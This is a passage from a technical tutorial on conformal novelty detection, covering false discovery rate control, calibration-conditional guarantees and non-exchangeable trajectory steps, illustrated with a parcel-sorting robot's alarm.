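Bates and colleagues proved that split-conformal p-values are PRDS if the scores have no ties and the inliers are independent of one another and of the reference data. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* extends this result from independent to exchangeable cases. It also shows that the FDR reaches its upper bound, π₀α, when α(n + 1)/m is a whole number. Both results hold on average over calibration sets as well as batches.

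### Fisher's combination test fails

Sometimes the operator wants a single answer about the whole batch, such as whether anything has changed since last month. The null hypothesis is then that the batch contains no outliers at all. Fisher's combination test, a widely used method for this, adds up the evidence from all m p-values:

$$T = -2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_i.$$

If the p-values are independent and uniform, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 2m. The test raises an alarm when T is above the 95th percentile of that distribution.

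With conformal p-values, this alarm goes off far too often. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is γ times as large as the calibration set and both grow, the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test tends to

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and 1.645 is its 95th percentile. The limit is 5.8% for a batch a tenth the size of the calibration set and 12.2% for one of equal size. With three times as many test cases as calibration cases it is 20.5%, and it approaches 50% as the ratio grows. A particular calibration set can do much worse than this average. At a ratio of three, one calibration set in ten gives a false-alarm rate above 71.7%.

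The failure follows from the variance formula above. When m = γn, the shared calibration set multiplies the variance of T by about 1 + γ, but the chi-squared cutoff is calculated without this factor. At γ = 3, the standard deviation is twice the value used for the cutoff, so a cutoff meant to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean lies only 0.82 standard deviations above it.

BH avoids this problem because its extra false alarms tend to occur together. A calibration set with unusually low scores can cause dozens of false alarms in one batch, but the share of that batch's alarms that are false can't exceed 100%. Fisher's test instead adds up the same small shift over all the p-values, so the total grows with the size of the batch.

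The obvious correction is to divide T by √(1 + γ), but this is far too cautious because it shrinks the mean of T as well as its spread. The correction that Bates and colleagues prove valid for large samples shrinks only the distance from the mean. It raises an alarm when

$$2m + \frac{T-2m}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}$$

is above the usual chi-squared cutoff. With 100 calibration runs and 300 new ones, T has a mean of about 600 and the usual cutoff is about 658. The correction moves the cutoff for T to about 716.

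### Estimating the share of inliers

BH keeps the FDR at or below π₀α, so when a batch contains many outliers it is stricter than it has to be. If the operator knew π₀, they could run BH at level α/π₀ instead. John Storey's correction estimates π₀ from the large p-values, which come mostly from inliers:

$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + \#\{i : p_i \ge \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)}.$$

In the table of ten runs, three p-values are at least λ = 0.5, so the estimate is (1 + 3)/(10 × 0.5) = 0.8. The operator then runs BH at 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The limit at rank 4 rises from 0.04 to 0.05, and BH flags the fourth run too.

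This correction can break FDR control for p-values that are merely PRDS. Bates and colleagues proved that it keeps the FDR at or below α for conformal p-values if λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1). *Adaptive novelty detection* extends the result to exchangeable data and gives an example in which conformal p-values do better than p-values computed from the true inlier distribution. All the measurements in the example share a random shift, as they might if that day's lighting affected every image. When the shift was large, Storey's procedure had an FDR well above its 20% target with p-values from the true distribution. With conformal p-values it kept to the target, but only because the calibration cases had the same shift as the new ones.

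The correction does little for the parcel robot's operator if 1% of runs are outliers, because dividing α by 0.99 barely changes it. It helps more when outliers are common, but the operator has to choose λ. Gao and Roquain (2026), in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection*, describe 1/2 as a common default and note that no λ is best in every case. Their min-Storey estimator takes the smallest estimate of π₀ over a range of λ. The smallest of many estimates would tend to be too low, so they multiply it by a factor, found by simulation, that is large enough to restore FDR control and approaches 1 as the samples grow.

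A second version handles outliers with very large p-values, which inflate Storey's count. These occur when some outliers get scores typical of especially ordinary cases. The interval-min-Storey estimator looks for an interval of p-values that contains few cases for its length, and the procedure never flags a p-value above a cap that lies below the interval. In a simulation with 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, half of them outliers, plain BH flagged 99.7 cases on average. The best version of Storey's estimator with a fixed λ raised this to 106.8, min-Storey to 107.6 and interval-min-Storey to 112.6. The interval version flagged only 13% more cases than plain BH, even though Gao and Roquain designed the example to include misleadingly large p-values, which favours that version.

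The same work corrects the count to include p-values equal to λ, a detail that is easy to get wrong in code. Conformal p-values often equal λ exactly, and if the count leaves them out, an expected value that must be at most 1 for the proof to hold can reach about 1.37.

### How many calibration cases a batch needs

With n calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For BH to flag r runs out of m, the largest of their p-values has to be at most αr/m, which is possible only if

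$$\frac{1}{n+1}\le\frac{\alpha r}{m}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{m}{\alpha r}-1.$$

The operator needs at least 9,999 calibration runs to flag a single outlier among 1,000 new runs at an FDR of 0.1. If ten outliers all reach the smallest possible p-value, 999 are enough. With the 99 runs used so far, BH can't flag anything unless at least 100 of the 1,000 new runs outrank every calibration run. A Bonferroni correction at the same level would need 9,999 calibration runs however many outliers there were, because it holds each p-value to the same threshold regardless of the others.

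This limit arises because a small calibration set gives little information about rare events. An inlier outranks all 999 calibration runs with probability 1/1,000, so a batch of 1,000 contains about one such inlier on average. If only one run in the batch outranks them all, it could easily be that inlier. With 9,999 calibration runs, the average falls to about 0.1, so a single run that outranks them all is much stronger evidence of an outlier.

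Dividing the week's runs into ten batches of 100 lets BH flag a single outlier in a batch with only 999 calibration runs, but it then controls the FDR only within each batch, not across the week. If the week contains one outlier, each of the nine batches without it has a 10% chance of a false alarm, so the operator should expect about 0.9 batches with false alarms for every outlier found. Close to half of the week's flags may therefore be false.

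*Adaptive novelty detection* recommends a calibration set as large as the test batch if there are enough normal cases. With a batch of 1,000 and α = 0.1, BH will then flag either no cases or at least ten. This calibration size suits screening tasks where many outliers are expected, but it would not let an operator find a single broken run.

### Scores that learn from the batch

A detector trained only on normal runs has no information about the faults in a new batch. If a worn gripper causes 50 similar failures, training on the batch as well could help the detector use what those failures have in common. AdaDetect can do this because it trains a classifier to distinguish normal runs from a mixture that includes the new ones. In one demonstration, the normal cases were handwritten 4s and the classifier had to find 9s among the new images.

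The mixture consists mostly of inliers, which might seem to spoil the training. Let f₀ be the density of the inliers, f₁ that of the outliers and w the share of outliers in the mixture. A good classifier learns to rank cases by the ratio of the mixture's density to that of the normal runs:

$$\frac{(1-w)f_0 + w f_1}{f_0} = 1 - w + w\,\frac{f_1}{f_0}.$$

This rises with f₁/f₀, so it ranks the cases in the same order as a comparison of pure outliers with pure inliers would. No other score finds more outliers than f₁/f₀ does at the same level of an error rate closely related to the FDR. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks that output probabilities, leads towards this ratio. Training with the hinge loss used in support-vector machines does not, because its ideal solution shows only which side of a boundary a case is on.

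AdaDetect's power depends on how many outliers its classifier has to learn from. With 99 calibration runs and 1,000 new ones, ten outliers make up less than 1% of the mixture, and the classifier may not detect them. AdaDetect also has to retrain the classifier for every batch.

Some other ways of using the data cannot rely on plain BH. Huo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency*, show that plain BH is valid if all the new cases share one score function and its training treats the calibration cases and the inliers among the new cases alike. Ordinary split calibration and AdaDetect both meet this condition. An operator who has recorded past failures can also meet it with a classifier trained on those failures and earlier normal runs, provided that the classifier is fixed before calibration.

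If each new case has its own score function, the operator needs a more computationally demanding procedure called conditional calibration. It runs BH once for every new case, each time on modified p-values with that case's own p-value set to zero, and sometimes drops some of the flags at random. With this procedure, Huo and colleagues can use every normal case for both training and calibration. For an arbitrary score, their p-value requires retraining under every reordering of the calibration cases and the new case, which is feasible only for tiny sets. If the score treats those cases symmetrically, only one score function has to be trained per new case.

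Some methods use side information, such as the time or place of each case, to favour the cases most likely to be outliers. The method in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) controls the FDR with weights learned from the batch, but it needs an extra set of normal cases as large as the batch.

### Removing the luck of the split

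*Derandomized Novelty Detection* averages the evidence over repeated splits, say ten, so that the flags depend less on any one of them. For each split, the method trains a detector and uses BH, at a level stricter than the final target, to find a cutoff for the scores. A new run below the cutoff gets 0. A run at or above it gets

$$e = \frac{n+1}{1+c},$$

where c is the number of calibration runs at or above the cutoff. Once every run has an average over the splits, a counterpart of BH called e-BH flags the k runs with the highest averages, for the largest k at which all k averages are at least m/(αk).

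With 999 calibration runs, 1,000 new runs and α = 0.1, suppose the cutoff lies above every calibration score in every split. A new run that passes the cutoff in every split then has an average e-value of 1,000, and e-BH flags such runs if there are at least ten of them, the same minimum as for BH. A run that passes in only half of the splits averages 500, so e-BH can flag it only as part of a group of at least 20.

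These numbers are not strictly e-values, because the expected value for a particular inlier may exceed 1. The FDR proof requires only that the expected values for all inliers in the batch sum to at most m. An operator can therefore use the numbers to choose which runs to flag in a batch, but shouldn't read one run's number as evidence about that run alone. In the published simulations, the method often lost little power compared with a single split, but it requires training one detector per split.

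### Bounds for the batch at hand

Even with an FDR of 10%, the share of inliers among the flagged cases in any one batch (the false discovery proportion) could be 0% or 40%. The FDR guarantee also requires the operator to fix α in advance. If BH at 5% flags too few runs and the operator tries 10% and then 15%, the FDR is no longer guaranteed to be at most 15%.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportion in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems with an upper bound on the false discovery proportion. The bound holds at every cutoff at once, with a probability the operator chooses, so the operator can pick any cutoff after looking at all the results.

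The method uses randomised p-values, and the dependence between those of inliers is known exactly. It depends only on ranks, so a computer can simulate a batch of inliers by drawing n + m random numbers between 0 and 1, treating the first n as calibration scores and computing p-values for the rest. For each simulated batch, the computer records how far the share of p-values at or below t rises above t, relative to √(t(1 − t)), and keeps the largest excess over a range of cutoffs. After many repetitions, the 90th percentile of these excesses gives a curve G(t). With probability at least 90%, the real batch has no more than mG(t) false alarms at any cutoff t. Dividing mG(t) by the number of flagged runs gives the bound.

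Two refinements tighten the bound on false alarms. The first uses the p-values to put an upper bound on the number of inliers in the batch, much as Storey's correction does. The second uses the bound at one cutoff to limit the false alarms at a looser one. Suppose the operator flags 80 runs at one cutoff, and at most 25 of them can be false alarms. If a looser cutoff flags 90 runs, at most 35 can be false alarms, because the ten extra flags can add no more than ten.

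Song and colleagues tested the bound on simulated batches of 1,000 cases, a tenth of them outliers, with 1,000 calibration cases. The true proportion stayed below the 90% bound at every cutoff in 96 of 100 trials. In a related task, choosing promising pairs of drugs and biological targets from real data, the bound held at every cutoff in 92 of 100 trials. They also simulated an analyst who starts BH at 5% and raises the level in steps of five points until it selects at least 5% of the cases. The final level was often below the true proportion, while the new bound consistently stayed above it.

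The bound is looser than one cutoff chosen in advance would require, and like the other methods here, it requires exchangeability. Its 90% probability is over the random draw of both the calibration set and the batch. An operator who compares a year of weekly batches with the same 999 calibration runs can't count on the bound holding in nine weeks out of ten, because an unlucky calibration set affects every week.

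## Guarantees for the one calibration set in use

Suppose a hundred warehouses buy the same parcel robot, and each collects 99 normal runs for calibration and sets its alarm at α = 0.05. The guarantee described so far applies only to the average across warehouses, which is that about 5% of normal runs set off the alarm. One warehouse may have a rate of 3% and another 8%, and each keeps its rate for as long as it uses the same calibration set.

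A marginal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and test cases. A calibration-conditional guarantee holds for the calibration set in use, except with a small probability δ over the draw of that set. With δ = 0.1, at least nine operators in ten can expect a false-alarm rate no higher than the one they asked for. Vladimir Vovk formalised the distinction for conformal methods in 2012, but the idea is much older. Bates and colleagues trace it to the statistical theory of tolerance regions, which are built to contain, say, at least 80% of a population with 99% probability.

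### The spread of the false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate that a calibration set produces has a known distribution if the runs are independent and no two scores tie. Let k be the integer part of (n + 1)α. The alarm flags a new run when its score is above the kth-highest calibration score. Once the calibration set is fixed, so is this threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that a new inlier scores above it.

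To find the distribution, replace each calibration score by its tail probability, the chance that a fresh inlier scores higher. Tail probabilities of inliers are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores, so the n calibration scores become n independent uniform numbers. The highest scores have the smallest tail probabilities, so the false-alarm rate is the kth-smallest of these numbers. For that number to equal x, one of the n has to land at x, k − 1 have to land below it and n − k above it. This gives the density

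$$\frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\;x^{k-1}(1-x)^{n-k},$$

which is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is μ = k/(n + 1), in agreement with the marginal guarantee, and its standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(n + 2)).

| Calibration runs, with α = 0.05 | Distribution of the false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 80% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Beta(5, 95) | 2.2 points | 2.5% to 7.9% |
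| 999 | Beta(50, 950) | 0.7 points | 4.1% to 5.9% |
| 9,999 | Beta(500, 9,500) | 0.2 points | 4.7% to 5.3% |

With 99 calibration runs, about 44% of operators have a false-alarm rate above 5%, and one in ten has a rate above 7.9%. Using ten times as many runs reduces the spread of these rates to about a third.

A lower target false-alarm rate α requires more calibration data, because the spread of the actual rate relative to the target is roughly 1/√k. With 1,600 calibration cases and α = 0.01, k is only 16, and Bates and colleagues warn that the actual rate could still exceed 1.5%. Under the Beta distribution, this happens for about one calibration set in thirty.

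With 99 shared calibration runs, the share of false alarms has a standard deviation of at least 2.2 percentage points no matter how many runs the operator tests, according to Song and colleagues' variance formula.

Randomised tie-breaking doesn't remove the error either. In *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, Deng and Fu (2026) fixed one calibration set of 500 simulated scores and tested 200,000 new inliers against it at α = 0.05. The false-alarm rate was 5.73% both with and without randomisation. The alarm also caught 46.5% of the simulated outliers, compared with 44.1% for a test that used the true distribution of inliers, but only because its threshold was too low. Without ties, randomisation moves a p-value by at most 1/(n + 1), while the random draw of the calibration set moves it by an amount of order 1/√n. For a score with a true tail probability of 5% and 99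 calibration runs, Deng and Fu's variance formula implies that about 98% of the variation in the randomised p-value comes from the calibration set.

### One threshold chosen in advance

An operator who needs just one threshold can use the Beta law directly, by choosing a higher calibration score as the threshold until the risk of exceeding α is small enough. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies this rule to alarms for language-model agents:

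1. Fix the false-alarm rate α and the confidence 1 − δ.
2. For each rank r, find the value that a Beta(r, n + 1 − r) variable stays below with probability 1 − δ.
3. Take the largest r for which this value is at most α.
4. Raise an alarm when a new score is strictly above the rth-highest calibration score.

For the parcel robot with 99 runs and α = δ = 0.05, r = 2, so the threshold is the second-highest calibration score, 7.6, instead of the fifth-highest, which the ordinary rule uses and which was 6.1 in the earlier example. A run with a score of 6.9 no longer sets off the alarm, and the average false-alarm rate falls to 2%. With 999 runs, the threshold moves only from the 50th-highest score to the 39th-highest, for an average rate of 3.9%.

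The strictest finite threshold is the highest calibration score. Its false-alarm rate exceeds α only if none of the n calibration runs falls in the top α of the inlier distribution, and this has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The operator needs that probability to be at most δ, so

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 calibration cases, compared with 19 for the marginal guarantee. At the same confidence, a 1% rate requires 299 cases and a 0.1% rate requires 2,995. With fewer cases than the minimum, Gao's procedure sets no alarm, as happened in a web agent audit that had 23 usable cases.

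The 59 cases have to be independent, not merely exchangeable. Suppose parcels arrive in shuffled lots of 60. Each lot has an 80% chance of containing exactly one oversized parcel and otherwise contains none. An oversized parcel is normal but gets a high score. The operator calibrates on 59 parcels from a lot and tests the last one, raising an alarm if it scores higher than all the others. The 60 parcels are exchangeable, so without ties the average false-alarm rate is 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. But in 21% of lots, the calibration parcels include no oversized one, and the last parcel then has a 6.25% chance of being oversized and setting off the alarm. The false-alarm rate is therefore above 5% for 21% of calibration sets, when the rule was supposed to limit this to 5% of them.

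Gao notes that tied scores make the bound more conservative but don't invalidate it, as long as the alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold. The confidence level applies to each calibration set separately, so an operator who collects a fresh set every month at 95% confidence has up to a 46% chance of at least one bad set in a year.

### P-values that hold for the set in use

The rule for one threshold is not enough for an operator who wants to choose the cutoff after seeing the scores, or who uses BH, where the cutoff depends on the batch. Bates and colleagues therefore correct the p-values so that they are valid at every cutoff at once. If p̃ is the corrected p-value of a new inlier, then

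$$P\Big(P(\tilde p \le t \mid \text{calibration set}) \le t \ \text{ for all } t\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is over the new run and the outer one is over the draw of the calibration set.

The construction uses the same uniform numbers as the Beta law. Write U₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ U₍ₙ₎ for n independent uniform numbers in increasing order, and find limits b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that

$$P\big(U_{(1)}\le b_1,\ \dots,\ U_{(n)}\le b_n\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

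The correction then replaces an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) by bᵢ, and leaves a p-value of 1 as it is.

To see why this works, take any cutoff t and let j be the largest rank with bⱼ ≤ t. The corrected p-value is at most t exactly when the new score is above the jth-highest calibration score. An inlier scores above it with probability U₍ⱼ₎, the tail probability of that calibration score. If all the limits hold, U₍ⱼ₎ ≤ bⱼ ≤ t, which is the guarantee. The argument covers every t, so the operator may pick the cutoff after looking at the data. It also limits the false-alarm rate for every threshold on the raw score.

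Treating the calibration set as fixed also makes the p-values of independent new runs independent of one another. An operator can therefore use the corrected p-values in any procedure designed for independent p-values, and the procedure's guarantee holds for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets. One such procedure is Fisher's combination test, which fails with ordinary conformal p-values.

For Fisher's test alone, however, a direct correction wastes less power on large batches. For calibration-conditional control in large samples, Bates and colleagues multiply the distance between the usual cutoff and the mean by

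$$1+\sqrt{\gamma}\,\frac{z_{1-\delta}}{z_{1-\alpha}},$$

where γ is the ratio of new runs to calibration runs and z is a percentile of the standard normal distribution. In the earlier example with 100 calibration runs and 300 new ones, the cutoff that was right on average was about 716. At α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the calibration-conditional cutoff is about 736.

### Four ways to choose the limits

Many sequences of limits satisfy the condition, and they differ in how much they raise small p-values. Small p-values matter most because the operator uses them to decide which runs to flag.

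The **Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz** (DKW) inequality is the standard bound on the distance between an observed distribution and the true one. It adds the same amount to every p-value:

$$b_i = \min\left\{\frac{i}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},\ 1\right\}.$$

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it adds about 0.039, which is harmless for a p-value of 0.5 but ruinous for one of 0.001. (The text of Bates and colleagues puts the corrected value of the smallest p-value above 0.1, but their formula gives 0.04.)

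The **Simes** adjustment comes from a generalisation of an inequality by the statistician R. J. Simes. It keeps the limits low for small p-values and gives up on the large ones. With h = n/2,

$$b_i = 1-\left(\delta\prod_{j=0}^{h-1}\frac{n+1-i-j}{n-j}\right)^{1/h}.$$

The smallest p-value becomes 1 − δ^(2/n), or about 0.0046 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. A p-value of 25/1,001 becomes about 0.038, and p-values above about one half become 1.

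The **asymptotic** adjustment adds an amount that depends on how uncertain each p-value is:

$$b_i = \min\left\{\frac{i}{n}+c\,\frac{\sqrt{i(n-i)}}{n\sqrt n},\ 1\right\}.$$

The constant c depends on n and δ. It is about 3 in this example and grows extremely slowly with n. The limits are tight over a wide range of p-values, but the proof applies only as the size of the calibration set tends to infinity.

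| With δ = 0.1 | DKW | Simes | Asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,001 becomes | 0.040 | 0.0046 | 0.004 |
| 25/1,001 becomes | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| 100/1,001 becomes | 0.139 | 0.142 | 0.128 |
| Highest ordinary p-value flagged at 0.05, n = 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Highest ordinary p-value flagged at 0.05, n = 10,000 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.044 |

The last two rows show how much stricter the adjustments make a single test. With 1,000 calibration cases, an operator who tests at 5% with the Simes adjustment is in effect applying a cutoff of 3.3% to the ordinary p-value. A larger calibration set barely helps, because this cutoff levels off near 3.6%. The DKW and asymptotic cutoffs, by contrast, approach 5% as the calibration set grows. The rule for one threshold chosen in advance is less strict than any of the three. At the same 90% confidence with 1,000 cases, it allows a cutoff of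 4.1%.

The **Monte Carlo** adjustment combines the last two methods. At each rank, it takes the lower of the Simes limit and an asymptotic-style limit, using simulated uniform numbers to tune the second so that all the limits hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. The simulation needs no data from the robot. Bates and colleagues report that it takes a few seconds on a personal computer for δ = 0.1 and up to 10,000 calibration cases. The combined limits follow the Simes limits for very small p-values and stay fairly close to the asymptotic curve for larger ones. Apart from simulation error, their guarantee holds for finite samples. Song and colleagues propose another set of simulated limits, built with the method they use to bound the false discovery proportion.

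For BH, how much an adjustment increases the smallest p-value matters more than the cutoff for a single test. An operator looking for one outlier among 1,000 new runs at an FDR of 0.1 needs 9,999 calibration runs with ordinary p-values, about 46,000 with the Simes adjustment, and about 150 million with DKW. If there are ten outliers and all of them outrank every calibration run, the operator needs 999 calibration runs with ordinary p-values and about 4,600 with Simes.

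### The price on seven data sets

Bates and colleagues tested the correction by simulating many operators, each with their own data. In the first experiment, each of 100 operators had 1,000 cases for training a detector, 1,000 for calibration and 100 future batches of 1,000 cases, with outliers making up a tenth of the cases in each batch. An operator's FDR is the share of false alarms among the flagged cases, averaged over that operator's batches. With ordinary p-values and a target of 10%, the average FDR across operators was below the target, but more than a tenth of the operators exceeded it. With each of the Simes, asymptotic and Monte Carlo corrections, at least 90% of operators stayed within the target.

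They then repeated the simulation on seven public data sets, including credit card fraud, network intrusions and mammograms. For each simulated operator, they drew half of the normal cases at random and split them between training an Isolation Forest and calibration. The calibration set had 2,000 cases for most data sets, but about 1,820 for Mammography and about 1,120 for Digits. Each operator had 100 test batches with 10% outliers. The target FDR was 20%, and they applied BH with Storey's correction and the Monte Carlo adjustment at δ = 0.1. In the table, the FDR is the 90th percentile over operators, so a value above 0.2 means that more than a tenth of them exceeded the target.

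| Data set | FDR, ordinary | FDR, corrected | Mean power, ordinary | Mean power, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 0.048 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover | 0.297 | 0.148 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Credit card | 0.228 | 0.202 | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| KDDCup99 | 0.230 | 0.168 | 0.754 | 0.684 |
| Mammography | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.059 |
| Digits | 0.266 | 0.173 | 0.417 | 0.096 |
| Shuttle | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.981 | 0.980 |

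With ordinary p-values, the 90th percentile was above the target on six of the seven data sets, all except ALOI, where the detector found almost nothing. It exceeded the target by about three points on Credit card, KDDCup99 and Shuttle, and by six to ten points on the other three. With the correction, it was at or below the target on every data set except Credit card, where the excess was trivial.

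The loss of power varied far more, from a tenth of a percentage point on Shuttle to more than three quarters of the detections on Digits. BH probably accounts for much of the difference, because its limit for each p-value rises with the number of cases it flags. On Shuttle, nearly all the outliers score well above the normal cases, so the limit stays high even after the correction. A Digits batch has about 75 outliers among 746 cases, and many of them look fairly normal. With the corrected p-values, BH can flag cases in such a batch only if it flags at least about 15, compared with three or four for ordinary p-values, so it may flag nothing when only a few outliers stand out.

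The correction reduces power less when evidence is pooled across cases. In another experiment, Bates and colleagues used Fisher's test to look for affected groups of ten cases at a target FDR of 10%. Half the cases in each affected group were outliers. The correction lowered mean power from 0.968 to 0.814 on Digits and from 0.599 to 0.334 on Mammography. On Shuttle, both ordinary and corrected p-values found every affected group. The 90th percentile of the FDR exceeded the target on all seven data sets with ordinary p-values, but only on Cover with corrected ones, where it was 0.12.

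The operators in the real-data experiments were not fully independent, because their cases came from the same pool. The power figures are also specific to an Isolation Forest with mostly default settings, and a detector that separated the handwritten digits better would presumably lose less power.

Hennhöfer and colleagues' nonconform package includes the Simes, asymptotic and Monte Carlo corrections as options. In 20 trials on the Shuttle dataset, all three reduced the 90th-percentile FDR but also lowered power somewhat. However, those trials used bootstrap calibration, which the proof doesn't cover.

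### When the stronger guarantee is worth it

Bates and colleagues leave this choice to the practitioner. A sensible first step is to use the Beta law to calculate how many extra false alarms an unlucky calibration set would cause. For the parcel robot with 99 runs, the unluckiest tenth of operators have at least 29 extra false alarms per 1,000 normal runs. If a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time and a missed jam can break the arm, those extra alarms are better than a correction that misses more jams. But if the operator has promised a client that the arm will stop on no more than 5% of normal runs, a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets is not enough, and the stronger guarantee is worth some lost power.

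Collecting more calibration runs, if the operator can, is usually better than applying a correction. Going from 99 to 999 runs lowers the 90th percentile of the false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 5.9% without making the alarm any stricter on average. With 9,999 runs, a single alarm set at 5% hardly needs correcting, although the false-alarm rate of one set at 0.1% still has a relative spread of about a third.

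The correction reduces power least when outliers are numerous and stand out clearly, as on Shuttle, and most when they are few or subtle. An operator with recorded failures can measure the loss by running both versions on them before choosing. Without such records, the loss is unknown, and it can be most of the alarm's power, as on Digits. A larger δ is a possible compromise. Raising δ to 0.25 lowers the smallest Simes p-value for 1,000 calibration cases from 0.0046 to 0.0028, but one operator in four may then have a calibration set for which the guarantee fails.

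## Why the steps of a trajectory are not exchangeable

In the examples so far, a case was usually a whole run of the parcel robot. An operator who wants to stop the arm before it jams has to judge single steps. The steps within a run are not exchangeable, so p-values that treat them as separate cases can be far too small, even with 1,900 calibration scores from 19 runs of 100 steps each.

### Three causes

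Neighbouring steps resemble each other. If a shadow falls across the belt at step 40, it is probably still there at step 41, and both images score high. This temporal dependence can occur even when the overall distribution never changes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a temperature forecast calibrated during a long mild spell. If a heat spike arrives just before the test period, the next day will probably be hot too, so its forecast error is not a random draw from the calibration errors.

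The distribution also changes over an episode, as the arm reaches, grips, lifts and places. Suppose gripping takes 5 of every 100 steps and always scores higher than the other 95. An alarm set to flag the top 5% of all steps will flag nearly every normal grip and miss a fault during lifting unless it scores higher than a grip. The false-alarm rate per step is still about 5%, but the alarm sounds in nearly every episode.

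Finally, the agent's actions and memory affect what it observes next. If a robot arm nudges a parcel, the next image shows the parcel in its new position. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, describe a two-armed robot's next state as a function of a window of past states and actions. One crooked grip can therefore lead to many unfamiliar images in a row, even in an episode that ends well. Memory in the detector has a similar effect. If the score is the distance between the current image and the previous one, one odd image raises two consecutive scores. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, point out that such scores are not exchangeable even when the underlying data are.

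More calibration steps reduce the harm from temporal dependence, but they don't help if the distribution has changed since calibration. Feedback from the agent's actions can cause either problem.

### Nineteen episodes counted as 1,900 cases

An extreme example shows how pooling goes wrong. Suppose lighting varies between episodes but not within them, and the novelty score depends only on lighting. All 100 steps of an episode then have the same score. If the operator pools all 1,900 scores from 19 normal episodes into one calibration set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,901, or about 0.0005.

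The new episode is normal too. Its score has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest of the 20 episodes, and if it is, each of its steps gets a p-value of 1/1,901. A p-value this low should occur at most once in 1,901 normal steps, but here it occurs once in 20. In general, if j calibration episodes score higher than the new one, the pooled p-value is (1 + 100j)/1,901, whereas the correct one is (1 + j)/20.

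| Level α | False-alarm rate per step, pooled steps | False-alarm rate, one score per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 10% |

At levels of 0.05 and 0.10, pooling happens not to raise the average false-alarm rate. At 0.001, the rate is 50 times the level the operator chose. The 1,900 steps carry only as much information as 19 cases, which is too little to set an alarm at 0.001. This is easy to miss because the pooled formula can still produce p-values below 0.001.

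Pooling also makes the false-alarm rate look more certain than it is. With 1,900 independent cases and α = 0.05, the rate's standard deviation across calibration sets would be 0.5 percentage points. Here the threshold is the score of the highest-scoring episode, so the rate follows the Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 4.8 points and puts the rate above 10% for more than one operator in eight.

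Real scores vary within an episode, so the loss is usually smaller. Suppose the operator fixes a threshold and records whether each step exceeds it, and any two results from the same episode have correlation ρ. The variance of the average result is then 1 + 99ρ times what it would be for independent steps. With ρ = 0.1, this factor is 10.9, so 1,900 steps estimate the false-alarm rate about as precisely as 174 independent cases would.

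### Bounds for one long series

Some systems run continuously and have no episodes. Suppose a conveyor monitor calibrates on n consecutive steps of normal operation and then tests the next step. A false alarm is now an alarm raised while the series continues normally.

Most of the theory for this setting concerns forecasts. A conformal forecast is a range of values that should contain the next observation with probability 1 − α, and its coverage is the actual probability that it does. If the novelty score is the size of the forecast error, the observation falls outside the range exactly when the conformal alarm sounds. So if coverage falls two percentage points below 1 − α, the false-alarm rate rises two points above α.

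*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), by Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani, limits this excess for any sequence of scores. The limit uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let S be the sequence of n calibration scores followed by the new one, and let Sⁱ be the same sequence after the new score and score i trade places. Then

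$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(S,S^i).$$

The bound follows from a small extension of the rank argument. The alarm sounds when the last score is among the highest α(n + 1) of all n + 1 scores. Swapping the last score with score i turns the list S into Sⁱ and changes the probability of an alarm by at most the distance between S and Sⁱ. After the swap, the last score is score i. At most a share α of the scores can be among the highest α(n + 1), so averaging over every i gives the bound.

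If the scores are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the bound reduces to the usual guarantee. But the bound can be useless for a smooth series. If scores change only slightly from one step to the next, moving the newest score a thousand steps earlier creates a jump that would almost never occur in the real series. The distance is then close to 1 for nearly every i, so the bound only limits the false-alarm rate to roughly 100%.

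#### Mixing

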